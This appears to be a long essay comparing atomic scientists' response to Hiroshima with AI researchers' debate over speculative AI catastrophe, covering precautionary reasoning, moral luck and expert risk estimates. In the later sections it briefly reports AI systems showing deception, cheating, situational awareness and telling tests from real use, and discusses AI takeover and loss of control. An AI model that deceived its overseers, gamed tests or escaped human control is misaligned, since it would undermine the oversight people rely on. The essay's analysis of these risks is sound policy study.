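The Franck Report, written two months before Hiroshima, contained most of the arguments that the scientists' movement made after the bombing, but far more physicists acted on those arguments afterwards than before. A catastrophe can move people to act in at least four ways. It can give them new evidence, and it can make a danger vivid to those who already believed in it. It can create common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. It can also leave people answerable for something that has happened. A profession that examines its responsibilities before a catastrophe has to get these things from somewhere else or manage without them.

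### New evidence

How far an event should change someone's mind depends on what that person believed beforehand. Two imaginary physicists on 5 August 1945, with invented probabilities, illustrate this. One works at Los Alamos, saw the Trinity test, and gives a probability of 0.95 that an atomic bomb will work when an aircraft drops it. The other teaches at a university, has heard nothing of the project, and gives a probability of 0.01 that any such bomb will work that year. When the news of Hiroshima comes, both raise their probability to 1, an increase of 0.05 for the Los Alamos physicist and 0.99 for the teacher. Information theory measures the surprise in an event, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its prior probability. By that measure, the Los Alamos physicist learned 0.07 bits from Hiroshima and the teacher learned 6.6, about ninety times as much.

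The difference carries over to any belief that depends on the bomb. Suppose both physicists put the probability of an arms race at 0.8 if atomic bombs work and at zero if they don't. When they learn that the bomb works, the Los Alamos physicist's estimate of an arms race rises from 0.76 to 0.80, and the teacher's rises from 0.008 to 0.80. The teacher's values and opinion of what governments do with weapons have not changed. But a hundredfold rise in the expected danger could easily turn an indifferent person into a campaigner, and an observer might well mistake this for a change of conscience.

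Real outsiders could know a great deal of physics and still be in the teacher's position. In the Farm Hall transcript from German History in Documents and Images, Werner Heisenberg, who had directed the German uranium work, first said he did not believe a word of the news. About a year earlier, someone from the German Foreign Office had asked him whether the Americans might be able to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and he had answered no with complete conviction. Hahn had thought a bomb was another twenty years away. The official announcement at nine o'clock ended the disbelief, and within minutes the prisoners were arguing about how the Americans had separated the uranium.

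For the insiders, the figure of 0.95 covers two different bombs. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) explains that the Hiroshima weapon fired one piece of uranium at another, and that Los Alamos had tested its components so thoroughly that nobody thought a full trial necessary. The plutonium bomb used explosives to crush a sphere, and most of the scientists doubted it enough that they would not send it into combat untested. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the laboratory's best estimate of the yield six days before Trinity was 4,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer reputedly picked 200 tons in a betting pool, and then bet ten dollars against a colleague's salary that the device would not work. The yield was about 21,000 tons, according to *The Trinity Test*. Anyone who had shared Oppenheimer's doubts therefore got the main evidence on 16 July, three weeks before the bombing of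 Hiroshima. A test can show that a technology works before it causes a disaster.

The Trinity test did not show what the bomb would do to people. On 17 August Michihiko Hachiya, a doctor in Hiroshima, noticed many of his patients losing their hair and developing small haemorrhages under the skin. Some who had seemed to be recovering from minor injuries died. Malloy, in *A Very Pleasant Way to Die*, says that General Groves telephoned an army surgeon on 25 August, seeking confirmation that reports of such deaths were propaganda. The surgeon, who had no expertise in radiation, gave it. Groves had also ordered survey teams to Japan, and they found that the reports were true. Later estimates put deaths from acute radiation exposure at about 15 to 20 per cent of the total casualties (Wellerstein, 2012, *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?*).

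Some of the project's scientists could have told Groves this before Hiroshima, since part of what the leaders learned from the bombing was already in the project's own files. Physicists had recognised in 1940 that radiation from fission might kill people, and project doctors studied its effects on animals and humans during the war. But Oppenheimer thought about the weapon almost entirely in terms of blast and heat, and information he did not pass on to Groves never reached Truman. *A new chilling secret about the Manhattan Project* (2023) reports that insiders had also assumed that anyone close enough to receive a lethal dose would die from the explosion anyway. Malloy thinks that a proper discussion of radiation among Truman's advisers might have influenced how the United States used the bomb, while Wellerstein doubts that it would have stopped the attack.

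Hiroshima also showed that the government would bomb a city without warning, which many of the Chicago scientists had hoped to prevent. The bombing was much weaker evidence that an arms race would follow, the danger that had worried Bohr and Franck most. The decisive evidence for that came with the Soviet test of 1949.

### Vividness

People can believe that a danger is real and still give it little weight in their decisions. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how that weight depends on the way people learn about a risk in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). A hundred students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles for real money, at two cents a point. Half of them read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble, and each click drew one outcome from that gamble. They could click as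 often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. The experiment used six pairs of gambles, and 25 students in each half faced any one pair. The results for three of the pairs are below.

| Gamble with a rare outcome | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
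| 80% chance of winning 4 points (the rare outcome is winning nothing) | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Students who had read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while those who had learned by clicking chose as if it were less likely.

The 10 per cent chance of a large loss is the closest of these to a catastrophe. Of the 25 students who sampled that pair, 12 saw the large loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. Most students drew too few times to judge the odds accurately. The median was 15 draws across both buttons, and someone who draws seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome whose probability is 10 per cent. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted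 75 per cent of the final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

Psychologists dispute the cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, cite Fox and Hadar's suggestion that the students had simply seen too few rare outcomes, but argue that sampling error does not fully explain the result. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students reasoned sensibly from poor samples. But on either account, people who have had a long run without accidents will often act as if accidents were rarer than they are.

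Hertwig and colleagues compare a doctor, who has vaccinated many children and rarely seen a bad reaction, with a parent who has just read that about one vaccinated child in 14,000 has a seizure. A developer who has released many AI models without a disaster is in the doctor's position. A disaster would make the rare event part of the developer's own experience, and for a while the most recent part. The developer may still be right to be calm, since doctors have good reason to recommend vaccines and a long record without disasters is some evidence of safety.

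This explanation fits the physicists much less well. They had no experience of atomic bombs proving harmless to reassure them, and before August 1945 they knew only from descriptions and calculations what such a weapon would do to a city. The students who learned from descriptions, as the physicists did, gave rare events too much weight. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny (the largest loss was 64 cents), and the students did not have to picture anyone's suffering.

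The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the problem was the size of the harm, whatever its probability. In a 1957 essay excerpted on the website Aphelis, he described a growing gap between what people can do and what they can imagine, and wrote that we are "unable to conceive what we can construct". He thought the gap extended to feeling. In a 1956 passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that people could bomb hundreds of thousands but could not sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse. Anders later called modern people "inverted Utopians" because they build things they cannot picture, whereas ordinary utopians picture a society they cannot build. *Fear of AI is nothing new* applies the phrase to the public's failure to imagine what AI may do.

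On this view, even a catastrophe does not make its own scale imaginable. Anders said the radio news of 6 August 1945 left him in a stupor, and that he could not write about it until the early 1950s. His claim is hard to test, because nobody knows how much imagination would be enough, but it fits how unevenly the bomb became vivid to its makers. For some, it became vivid at the Trinity test, before anyone had dropped an atomic bomb on a city. Rabi remembered a chill setting in after the first euphoria, and Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, called the explosion a "foul and awesome display". *The Trinity Test* adds that horror and remorse are especially common in later writings, which may partly reflect what the writers had learned since.

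Anders recommended a deliberate effort to feel fear. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to "have the courage to be afraid", in proportion to the danger. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy also argued for acting from fear of a future harm. If such an effort can succeed, a danger can become vivid without a disaster. But imagination is a much less reliable source of fear than newspaper reports of Hiroshima, and it can make people just as afraid of dangers that do not exist.

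### Common knowledge

A physicist who heard the news on 6 August also knew that colleagues, neighbours and politicians were hearing it. People who learn something privately do not know that others have learned it too. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran an experiment that may explain why this difference affects what people do. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent after a few minutes and watched from behind a one-way mirror as it thickened.

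Seventy-five per cent of the students who sat alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups (38 per cent). If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In another version of the experiment, each student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only 10 per cent of students reported it.

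Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bases an argument about AI on this result in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is fairly poor evidence of a fire. In a passage that Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes, he cannot recall an alarm that ever turned out to mean a real fire, and he considers smoke coming from under a door stronger evidence. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

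Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Yudkowsky claims that no event will serve as an alarm for it, so people who are waiting for permission to worry will wait too long. He adds that important technologies often seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to the work. Hahn's figure of twenty years is an extreme case, since he mentioned it on the evening the BBC announced the bomb. Szilard, however, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. People have also predicted AI too early, and a MetaFilter reader replied to Yudkowsky that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

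*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm, which is about what AI can do and usually involves no damage, from a warning shot. By that standard, an announcement of the Trinity test could have served as an alarm for physicists outside the project, but they got news of a destroyed city instead.

A result about students in a smoky room may not apply to a profession. The experiment had only eight groups of three, and each session lasted only minutes. Physicists and machine learning researchers have years to talk to one another, take polls and publish letters. They also know far more about the danger than a student knows about a strange vapour. This should make it easier for them to discover what their colleagues really think. In Chicago in July 1945, for example, a physicist would only have had to read the poll results on a noticeboard to find out.

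Other differences make a profession slower to speak out. A student who reports smoke only has to walk down a corridor, while Rotblat's colleagues thought that speaking out would hurt their careers. Professional reputations also last, and Szilard's early call for secrecy had hurt his. And colleagues can hide their feelings as well as strangers can. At Farm Hall the prisoners agreed not to show their concern and played cards as usual until after midnight, although Walther Gerlach had been sobbing in his bedroom earlier.

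The experiment also does not establish that embarrassment was the cause. The students may have taken the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless, or each may have counted on someone else to deal with it, which is the CNM textbook's explanation. An alarm helps people who are embarrassed or have misread the others' calm, but it does little for people who all assume that the problem is someone else's job. Many physicists at Los Alamos were content to let others decide, by Rotblat's account, and common knowledge of the danger would not by itself have changed that.

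The fission physicists' self-censorship in 1940 is one case against the need for an alarm. Yudkowsky could reply that the German advance through France was an alarm, but it concerned the war and not the physics. People can sometimes organise around a danger if a related event has already made it respectable to be afraid. They may not need an event at all if they can find out how many others are afraid. The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies gave anyone who had kept quiet about the same worry a rough idea of how many colleagues shared it. Common knowledge is probably the easiest of the four contributions to get without a disaster.

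### The war and the secrecy ended too

The government could have created the same common knowledge with a press release. The war and much of the secrecy ended within weeks of the bombing, and by September Groves and Oppenheimer were showing reporters around the Trinity site.

Peace and the freedom to speak reached the same people at the same time as the catastrophe, but they are not part of what a catastrophe adds to an argument. If Japan had surrendered in July 1945 and Truman had then announced the bomb and published photographs of Trinity, outsiders would still have learned that atomic bombs work, and everyone would have known that everyone knew. The scientists could have spoken freely. The only difference would have been that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not destroyed. The Chicago group would very likely have campaigned anyway, since it already had its arguments and its authors. It is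 much harder to say whether thousands of others would have joined, and no evidence from 1945 can settle it.

The German prisoners offer a limited check. Their war had ended three months before Hiroshima, and the bombing did not free them or give them a public audience. Yet they went from disbelief to belief in one evening, and Hahn accepted blame before dinner. So the bombing could change what people believed and whether they accepted responsibility without peace or a free press arriving at the same time. The prisoners can show very little about conduct, where the physicists' movement differed most from what had come before, because there was hardly anything they could do.

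### An outcome to answer for

The deaths in a catastrophe can affect how much blame falls on the people who had some part in it. Philosophers discuss this effect as moral luck, an expression that Bernard Williams introduced expecting it to sound like a contradiction. In the usual example, two drivers have neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them, the brakes fail, and the child dies, while the other driver gets home without an accident. Thomas Nagel points out in *Moral Luck* (1979) that the driver who killed the child will blame himself for the death, but would have blamed himself only slightly for neglecting the brakes if no child had appeared. Yet the negligence was the same, and neither driver controlled where the child would run.

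This conflicts with a principle that most people find very plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the Control Principle. It holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. If it is true, two people who differ only in their luck deserve the same assessment.

Suppose two researchers each release an AI model after skipping the same test of whether it would help a poisoner. Nobody has misused the first model, but a man has killed forty people with the help of the second. Is the first researcher less to blame?

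One answer is that both researchers are equally blameworthy, because they made the same choice with the same information and a stranger determined the outcome. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts that the unlucky person is responsible for more things, here forty deaths, but denies that this makes the person more blameworthy. Experiments by Kneer and Machery, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give this answer some support. People who compared a harmful case with a harmless one tended to judge both agents equally blameworthy. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more if harm had followed, mostly because they then thought the agent had been more negligent. If ordinary blame works this way, outsiders who condemn a profession after a disaster may be inferring carelessness from the outcome, even though the decisions looked no different from ones that turned out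 well. It could equally mean that outsiders overlook carelessness in a profession that has been lucky.

The other answer is that the lucky researcher really is less to blame, because blame is for what people have done and only one of the two has helped to kill anyone. Nagel observes that the law punishes attempted murder less than murder, even when the attempt failed only because a bird flew into the bullet's path. He thinks the outcome partly determines what a person has done, but he also thinks that the Control Principle is not a simple mistake and that the conflict between the two ideas has no satisfactory solution.

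Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, looks for a position between these answers. She argues that it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice strictly requires. A driver who killed a child and felt no worse than a driver who got home safely would lack this virtue, even if both were equally negligent. Critics reply that people judge the unlucky driver to be worse, and do not merely want him to feel worse.

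The dispute matters less before the outcome than after it. In Nagel's example, a person who has left a baby in a running bath rushes upstairs, knowing that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. A researcher who skipped a test and whose model is still in use is in the same position. On either view, skipping the test was wrong, and the researcher has the same reason to go back and run it. The views differ over how much a death would add to the blame. Nagel also denies that success can excuse everything, because some actions are so risky that no result would make them right. All this assumes that the gamble was reckless. A researcher who ran every sensible test and was unlucky anyway would be closer to a driver who had checked his brakes before an accident.

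Even that driver would feel worse than a bystander. Williams called the feeling agent-regret, the pain of knowing that one's own action caused the harm, whether or not one was at fault. Hahn seems to have felt something like it. He had no part in building the American bomb, yet when a British officer told him about Hiroshima, he said his discovery made him feel personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Several of the other prisoners were lucky that their work produced no German bomb. One of them recalled the physicist Hans Geiger telling a meeting in September 1939 that the work must be done if there was the slightest chance of success. If it had succeeded, Geiger would have helped to cause any deaths the bomb caused.

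A person can feel remorse only after an act has done harm. Before that there is no victim to grieve for or compensate, and there may never be one. A person can feel guilty for having put others at risk, which is already a fault, and can dread becoming responsible for a disaster. But dread depends on a forecast and can disappear when the forecast changes. Hahn told the British officer that he had contemplated suicide when he first saw what his discovery might lead to. Later he was consoled when he heard that something in uranium absorbed neutrons and made a bomb impossible. After Hiroshima no measurement could console him, but when Heisenberg remarked that one might call the bombing the quickest way to end the war, Hahn said that this now consoled him.

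## Speculative harms and the case for acting without proof

Otto Hahn stopped dreading an atomic bomb when he heard that something in uranium absorbed neutrons, but he was wrong to be reassured. Until August 1945, the destruction of a city by such a bomb was a speculative harm, one predicted from argument or theory but never observed. Anyone who wants to reckon with their work in advance has to decide what to do about such harms. The decision is easier when scientists share a theory that lets them calculate whether the harm will happen. For some harms no agreed theory exists, and people have to rely on analogies, partial experiments and judgement.

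### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to think about bomb design. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air, and that the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Compton in person. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's figures, found assumptions he thought unjustified, and concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely.

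Bethe could do this because physicists agreed on what ignition would require. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, but hot air also loses energy, mainly through the X-rays that fast electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei. The burning can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared these rates in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Even assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as possible, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least about 1.6. They still recommended further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

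Accounts differ on how much risk the physicists accepted. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in 1959 about a conversation with Compton. She said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been above roughly three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. Compton lived for three years after her article appeared and never disputed it. But Bethe said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

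Compton and Bethe may have meant different things. Whether nitrogen can burn in this way is not a matter of chance, but a physicist can be unsure whether the calculation is right. Suppose one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a one in a hundred chance of ignition. These invented figures give a risk of one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit, even if the calculated risk is zero. Weapon designers did make serious mistakes. In 1954 they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

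Physicists can sometimes check a theoretical fear against observation. In 1999, after news reports that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the planet, a committee pointed out that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. Another group put the risk at no more than two in a hundred million and called this bound safe. According to AI Impacts, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that the bound still allowed for 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed limiting the risk to one in a quadrillion a year.

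### AI takeover has no comparable theory

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes, and in some versions they kill everyone. Researchers have no agreed method for calculating the probability of this. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, describes risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He complains that people who warn of extinction define the hazard far too vaguely, naming it only as "AI". By contrast, Teller's hazard was a specific reaction in a specific gas, and Bethe could look up much of what he needed to assess it.

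Some people estimate the probability of an AI takeover by dividing it into steps, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that this can mislead because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose there are four steps, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the probability of all four is about 0.06. If one underlying fact settles all of them, such as whether AI can become far more capable than people, the probability is 0.5. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, suggested averaging the product over the different values that experts give. This allows for disagreement about the numbers, but the experts still have no theory for deriving them.

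Researchers have observed some behaviours that could contribute to an AI takeover. Bengio said in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). That month Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good. By September the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). There is still no agreed theory of AI takeover, but there is now some evidence as well as argument. That evidence doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. As Davila Montenegro points out, someone who predicts dangerous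 capabilities by 2030 still has to argue separately that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail, and that everyone will die.

### The argument for acting early

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, claims no precision for the figure. He means that several basic disputes remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now. The general argument for acting on a speculative harm has four premises:

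1. The harm is possible.
2. It may be irreversible.
3. Trial and error cannot correct it.
4. Precaution costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

If all four premises are true, people should take precautions before anyone can prove that the harm is coming. The second and third premises are easy to confuse. The extinction of a bird species is irreversible, but people can learn from it how to save other birds, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to learn anything.

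The fourth premise is a comparison that can be written as a simple rule: act if p × r × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of that risk that the precaution removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution in the same units. With p = 0.05, r = 0.1, L = 1000 and C = 1, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1000 = 5. This is five times the cost, so under this rule the precaution is worth taking, even though the harm will probably never happen and the precaution would probably not stop it if it did.

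The conclusion reverses if p falls below 0.01, r below 0.02 or L below 200, or if C rises above 5, with the other three numbers unchanged in each case. The table shows the expected saving for three values of p that people have proposed for AI, with L kept at 1000. The rule favours acting where the saving is greater than 1. Two researchers who describe themselves as AI optimists gave 1 per cent for a catastrophic takeover, the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5 per cent for extinction or something similar, and Irving gave 50 per cent.

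| Probability of the harm | Precaution removes 10% of the risk | Precaution removes 1% | Precaution adds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | −25 |

People argue most about p, the probability of catastrophe, but r, the share of that risk a pause would remove, is at least as uncertain. A pause might add to the risk if only the most careful companies observed it and a careless one took the lead. In that case, a higher p makes the pause a worse idea. Two people who agree that AI is very dangerous could therefore disagree about whether to pause.

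Compton and Kent avoided most of these numbers by setting a limit on p alone. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Bengio seems to do the same, calling even a 1 per cent chance of a very bad outcome unacceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that his own limit might be as high as 2 per cent if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions. The researchers' median of 5 per cent is above both limits and about 17,000 times Compton's. People can use a limit on p to judge whether a risk is too high, but not to decide which precaution would reduce it.

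### Possibility and very large losses

The first premise is easy to accept but proves very little, because almost anything is possible. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio tries to make it more specific. An AI system would be dangerous if it could kill people and had a goal that gave it reason to, and he thinks both could happen. The simplest way for it to get such a goal is for someone to supply it deliberately. He wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That standard is demanding, since people can rarely prove that a danger is absent, but he defends it by pointing to how much is at stake.

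Critics answer that large stakes can justify anything. AI Impacts cites an analysis in which the number of future people could be as high as 10⁵⁴. If L is that large and r is 0.1, a harm with a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ carries an expected loss greater than the lives of everyone now on earth. Under the rule, people would have to drop everything else for a risk that no sane person would consider. The rule would also become useless for making decisions, because an opponent can always suggest that the precaution has some tiny chance of causing extinction too, perhaps by preventing the development of an AI that would have stopped a plague. Philosophers compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

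Bengio replies that 5 per cent is not a tiny probability and that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite. The worked example above does use ordinary numbers, but the argument then depends on the 5 per cent, which comes from a survey of researchers' intuitions. Bengio trusts such figures to some extent, much as he would economists' long-term predictions, but does not think they are enough to decide policy by themselves.

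### The victims of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might do serious harm, forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only one of the risks. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, which weakens irreversibility as an argument for precaution in particular.

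The expected-loss rule can accommodate this objection if C includes the people harmed by precaution. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. If a pause would remove a tenth of a 5 per cent risk of extinction, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive. On these invented figures, the pause would save more lives than it lost only if it lasted less than about six and a half years. Bengio makes the same comparison without numbers, and would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, so long as people also count the losses those precautions cause.

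### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, reject the third premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Inventors may make rapid progress, but hospitals, banks and factories take decades to reorganise their work around an invention. Accidents happen along the way, and people correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is above zero, and they don't think governments should base policy on probabilities for such risks. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source, through measures such as better defences against cyberattacks and protection for whistleblowers. They also fear that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would make society more fragile, because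 one company's failure could then affect everyone.

This is probably the best objection to the whole argument, because it proposes something that would be useful even if the alarm is mistaken. Its main weakness is that recovery requires time and survivors, and Bengio thinks there may not be time. An AI system that matched the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and he believes they might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using it every week. That counts somewhat against slow diffusion, although asking a chatbot for recipes does not give it control of anything. The two sides also overlap. Kapoor was one of the report's writers, Narayanan was a senior adviser,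 and the report describes resilience as important because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

Michael Lind, a critic of the alarm that spread in September 2026, takes a related view of the law in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, not "one" thing to regulate, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each use. He points out that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, agree on this despite agreeing on little else. Bengio had already answered the claim that existing laws are enough. He argued that companies have profited from harmful products before, as with the drug thalidomide, and that their lawyers find loopholes, which governments then close one at a time. He expects an AI more capable than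 any legal team to find loopholes faster than anyone can close them. Lind's approach looks strong for fraud or a faulty medical device, where an injured person can sue and the next company takes more care, but it offers much less protection against a first failure that nobody survives.

Many people also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, Bengio said he understood the distrust, but that independent experts had confirmed the recent misbehaviour of AI agents. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. This would shift the burden of proof to developers. But a drug company can first test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers, and nobody has an equally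 safe trial for an AI system that might escape control.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas proposed a way to decide without a probability. He argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, and humanity's existence may be at stake, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He reasoned that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while technology takes large steps quickly, and people have less freedom to correct a development once it gathers momentum. He allowed leaders to take grave risks to prevent a great evil, though not to bring about a great improvement, but he thought nobody had the right to gamble with humanity's existence for either purpose. In Buck's account, Compton similarly says that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

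Jonas's rule still needs some test of which bad forecasts deserve attention. Without one, anybody with a frightening enough story could veto any project. But it is hard to test a forecast's credibility without something like a probability. The rule also gives no clear answer when every option has a terrible forecast. Bengio describes competition with China as such a dilemma, because a slowdown might give an autocratic government an advantage, while a race might end in losing control of AI. He thinks losing control is worse, since everybody would lose.

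### Dupuy and the fated catastrophe

Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought the main obstacle to acting was disbelief. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "For an enlightened catastrophism"), he argued that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, because until it happens it seems only one possibility among many. His remedy was to treat the future as fixed, with the catastrophe already in it, and to act now with that future in mind.

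A forecast of catastrophe apparently cannot be both true and useful. If everybody believes it and takes precautions that work, the catastrophe never happens, so the forecast was false. If the forecast is true, the precautions must fail, and there is no point in taking them.

Dupuy answers that the fixed future contains the catastrophe as something like an accident, which will happen unless it fails to. His model was nuclear deterrence, in which the constant possibility of an accident keeps the catastrophe real to people without it taking place. But a catastrophe that may fail to happen is not quite fated, so the proposal looks much like taking a serious risk seriously. It may still be useful as an exercise in imagination. In a story by Anders that Dupuy retells, Noah dresses in mourning for the people who will drown in the flood, and that evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark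 so that the mourning will prove mistaken. The exercise can also backfire, since both physicists and AI developers have given inevitability as a reason to continue their work, as Tallarita found.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma for governments, in which acting early on AI and waiting for better evidence both carry risks, because AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. The dilemma is worst for the risks that scientists understand least. Researchers have good evidence about AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but for harms from future systems they depend on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Tests have also become less reliable, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) emphasizes the risk of delay, warning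 that clear evidence may come too late for governments to use. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

A change to the worked example shows when waiting is sensible. If the 5 per cent risk is spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay reduces the expected saving from 5 to 4.5. Suppose a year of research has a probability q of showing that the precaution is unnecessary, which would save its cost of 1. If the precaution would cost the same and work as well a year later, waiting is better only when q is above 0.5. Irving and the UN panel evidently doubt that such an answer will come in time. Someone who expects one soon, or who thinks most of the risk is decades away, has a good reason to wait.

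Developers have occasionally taken precautions without proof that a harm would happen. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues. The safeguards were much cheaper than not releasing the models, so this is a fairly easy case of precaution.

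### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for the kind of numbers the rule needs. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 AI risks for the five years to 2030. Each gave probabilities for several levels of harm, up to a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage.

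They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new measures for AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks. The last column gives r from the rule, calculated from the other two columns.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
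|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI with unintended goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

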